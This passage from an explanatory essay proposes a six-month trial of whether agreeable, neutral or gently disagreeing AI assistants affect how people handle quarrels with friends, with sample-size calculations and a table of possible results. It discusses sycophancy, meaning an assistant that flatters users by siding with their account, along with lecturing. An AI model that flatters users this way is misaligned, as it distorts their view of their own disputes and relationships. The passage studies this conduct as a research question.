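Lecturing is harder to detect, since every sentence of a lecture may be true, but the user's replies often reveal it. If the woman's messages shrink to "ok" and "I suppose so", she has probably stopped thinking about her friend and started waiting for the assistant to finish. Researchers can also measure reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be pushing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured it with a three-item questionnaire that would suit this purpose.

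Users may also leave for a more agreeable product. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles will help, because the agreeable style was the most popular in their test. They expect developers will have to change the models themselves, but a company that does so alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A fall in use wouldn't show where people went, so researchers would need to ask those who stopped whether they now talk to a friend, another assistant or nobody.

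Finally, people may tell a disagreeing assistant less. The woman could leave out the money, or say that she gave her friend two months' notice. Nobody could tell from the chat alone, but a researcher could find out by interviewing people about a quarrel before assigning them an assistant, then counting how many of the embarrassing facts they later typed. If people told a disagreeing assistant far fewer of these facts than a neutral one, its advice would be based on a flattering account, which would undo some of the benefit of its honesty.

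### A trial that would settle the main question

The trials so far relied mostly on what users said about themselves, and people don't always do what they intend. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that neither kind of advice changed incentivised behaviour, meaning choices with something at stake. In a better trial, researchers would watch people disagree with someone who matters to them.

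Knox and colleagues offer a useful guide to the comparisons. They count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would have been without it, or than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. Answering both parts takes at least three groups, and a neutral assistant adds a fourth:

| Group | What its members use for personal troubles |
|---|---|
| Agreeable | An assistant that takes their side |
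| Neutral | The same assistant without the agreement |
| Room for disagreement | The same assistant, which also raises the other person's side, disagrees when the account warrants it, offers rehearsal and suggests contacting the person |
| No assistant | Whatever they would otherwise do, apart from AI |

All three assistants should be equally warm and remember earlier conversations. The researchers could use *The Social Sycophancy Scale* to check whether users noticed the intended difference. They should also record how much people in the last group use AI anyway, since in 2026 many would find it hard to stop.

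Each participant would enrol with a close friend, partner or housemate, who wouldn't know which group the participant was in. The trial would last six months, which is far longer than the existing trials and gives most people time to fall out with somebody. It would include a follow-up at a year, because the benefits of plain speaking within couples took up to a year to appear.

At the start and at six months, the researchers would film each pair discussing an unresolved disagreement chosen by the friend. Observers who didn't know which group each participant was in would rate whether the participant let the friend finish speaking, could state the complaint accurately, and acknowledged her own part in the disagreement. The friend would separately rate how well the participant had listened. To avoid rewarding needless apologies, the observers would first read both people's accounts and judge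 whether an apology was owed.

Every two weeks, both people would also report any quarrels, who first tried to make up and whether they were on good terms again. These reports would show whether the friends were withdrawing, and would include repairs made off camera, such as the woman turning up with a cake.

The main outcome would be the observers' rating, and the main comparison would be between the agreeable group and the group with no assistant. The researchers should be able to detect an effect of d = 0.2, about the size of the fall in social satisfaction in the three-week trial. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

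n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7 per cent of people with an AI dropped out. With the same loss, the researchers would need to recruit 392 ÷ 0.843, or about 465 people per group, for a total of 1,860 participants and the same number of friends. More people would probably leave over six months than over three weeks, and with a 30 per cent loss each group would need 560.

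Imprecise ratings would further raise the number of people needed. If only 60 per cent of the variation in the observers' scores reflected real differences between people, a true effect of 0.2 would appear as about 0.15, and each group would need about 650 people to finish the study. Using several observers and filming two discussions would probably be cheaper than recruiting the extra pairs.

The possible results would point to different remedies:

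| Result at six months | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agreeable group handles disagreement worse than both the group with no assistant and the group with room for disagreement | The critics are right about agreeable assistants, and better design avoids the harm |
| All three AI groups do worse than the group with no assistant | The loss comes from replacing people, and changing the replies won't fix it |
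| No group differs from another | Six months of use causes no average loss much larger than d = 0.14, the margin of error with 392 people per group |
| The group with room for disagreement does better than the group with no assistant | An assistant can teach some of what friction teaches |

The trial would exclude people who have no one to enrol with and anyone afraid of the person they would have to argue with. Adolescents would need a separate version with safeguards and a longer follow-up, because critics expect the greatest harm at that age and results from 40-year-olds wouldn't address that concern.
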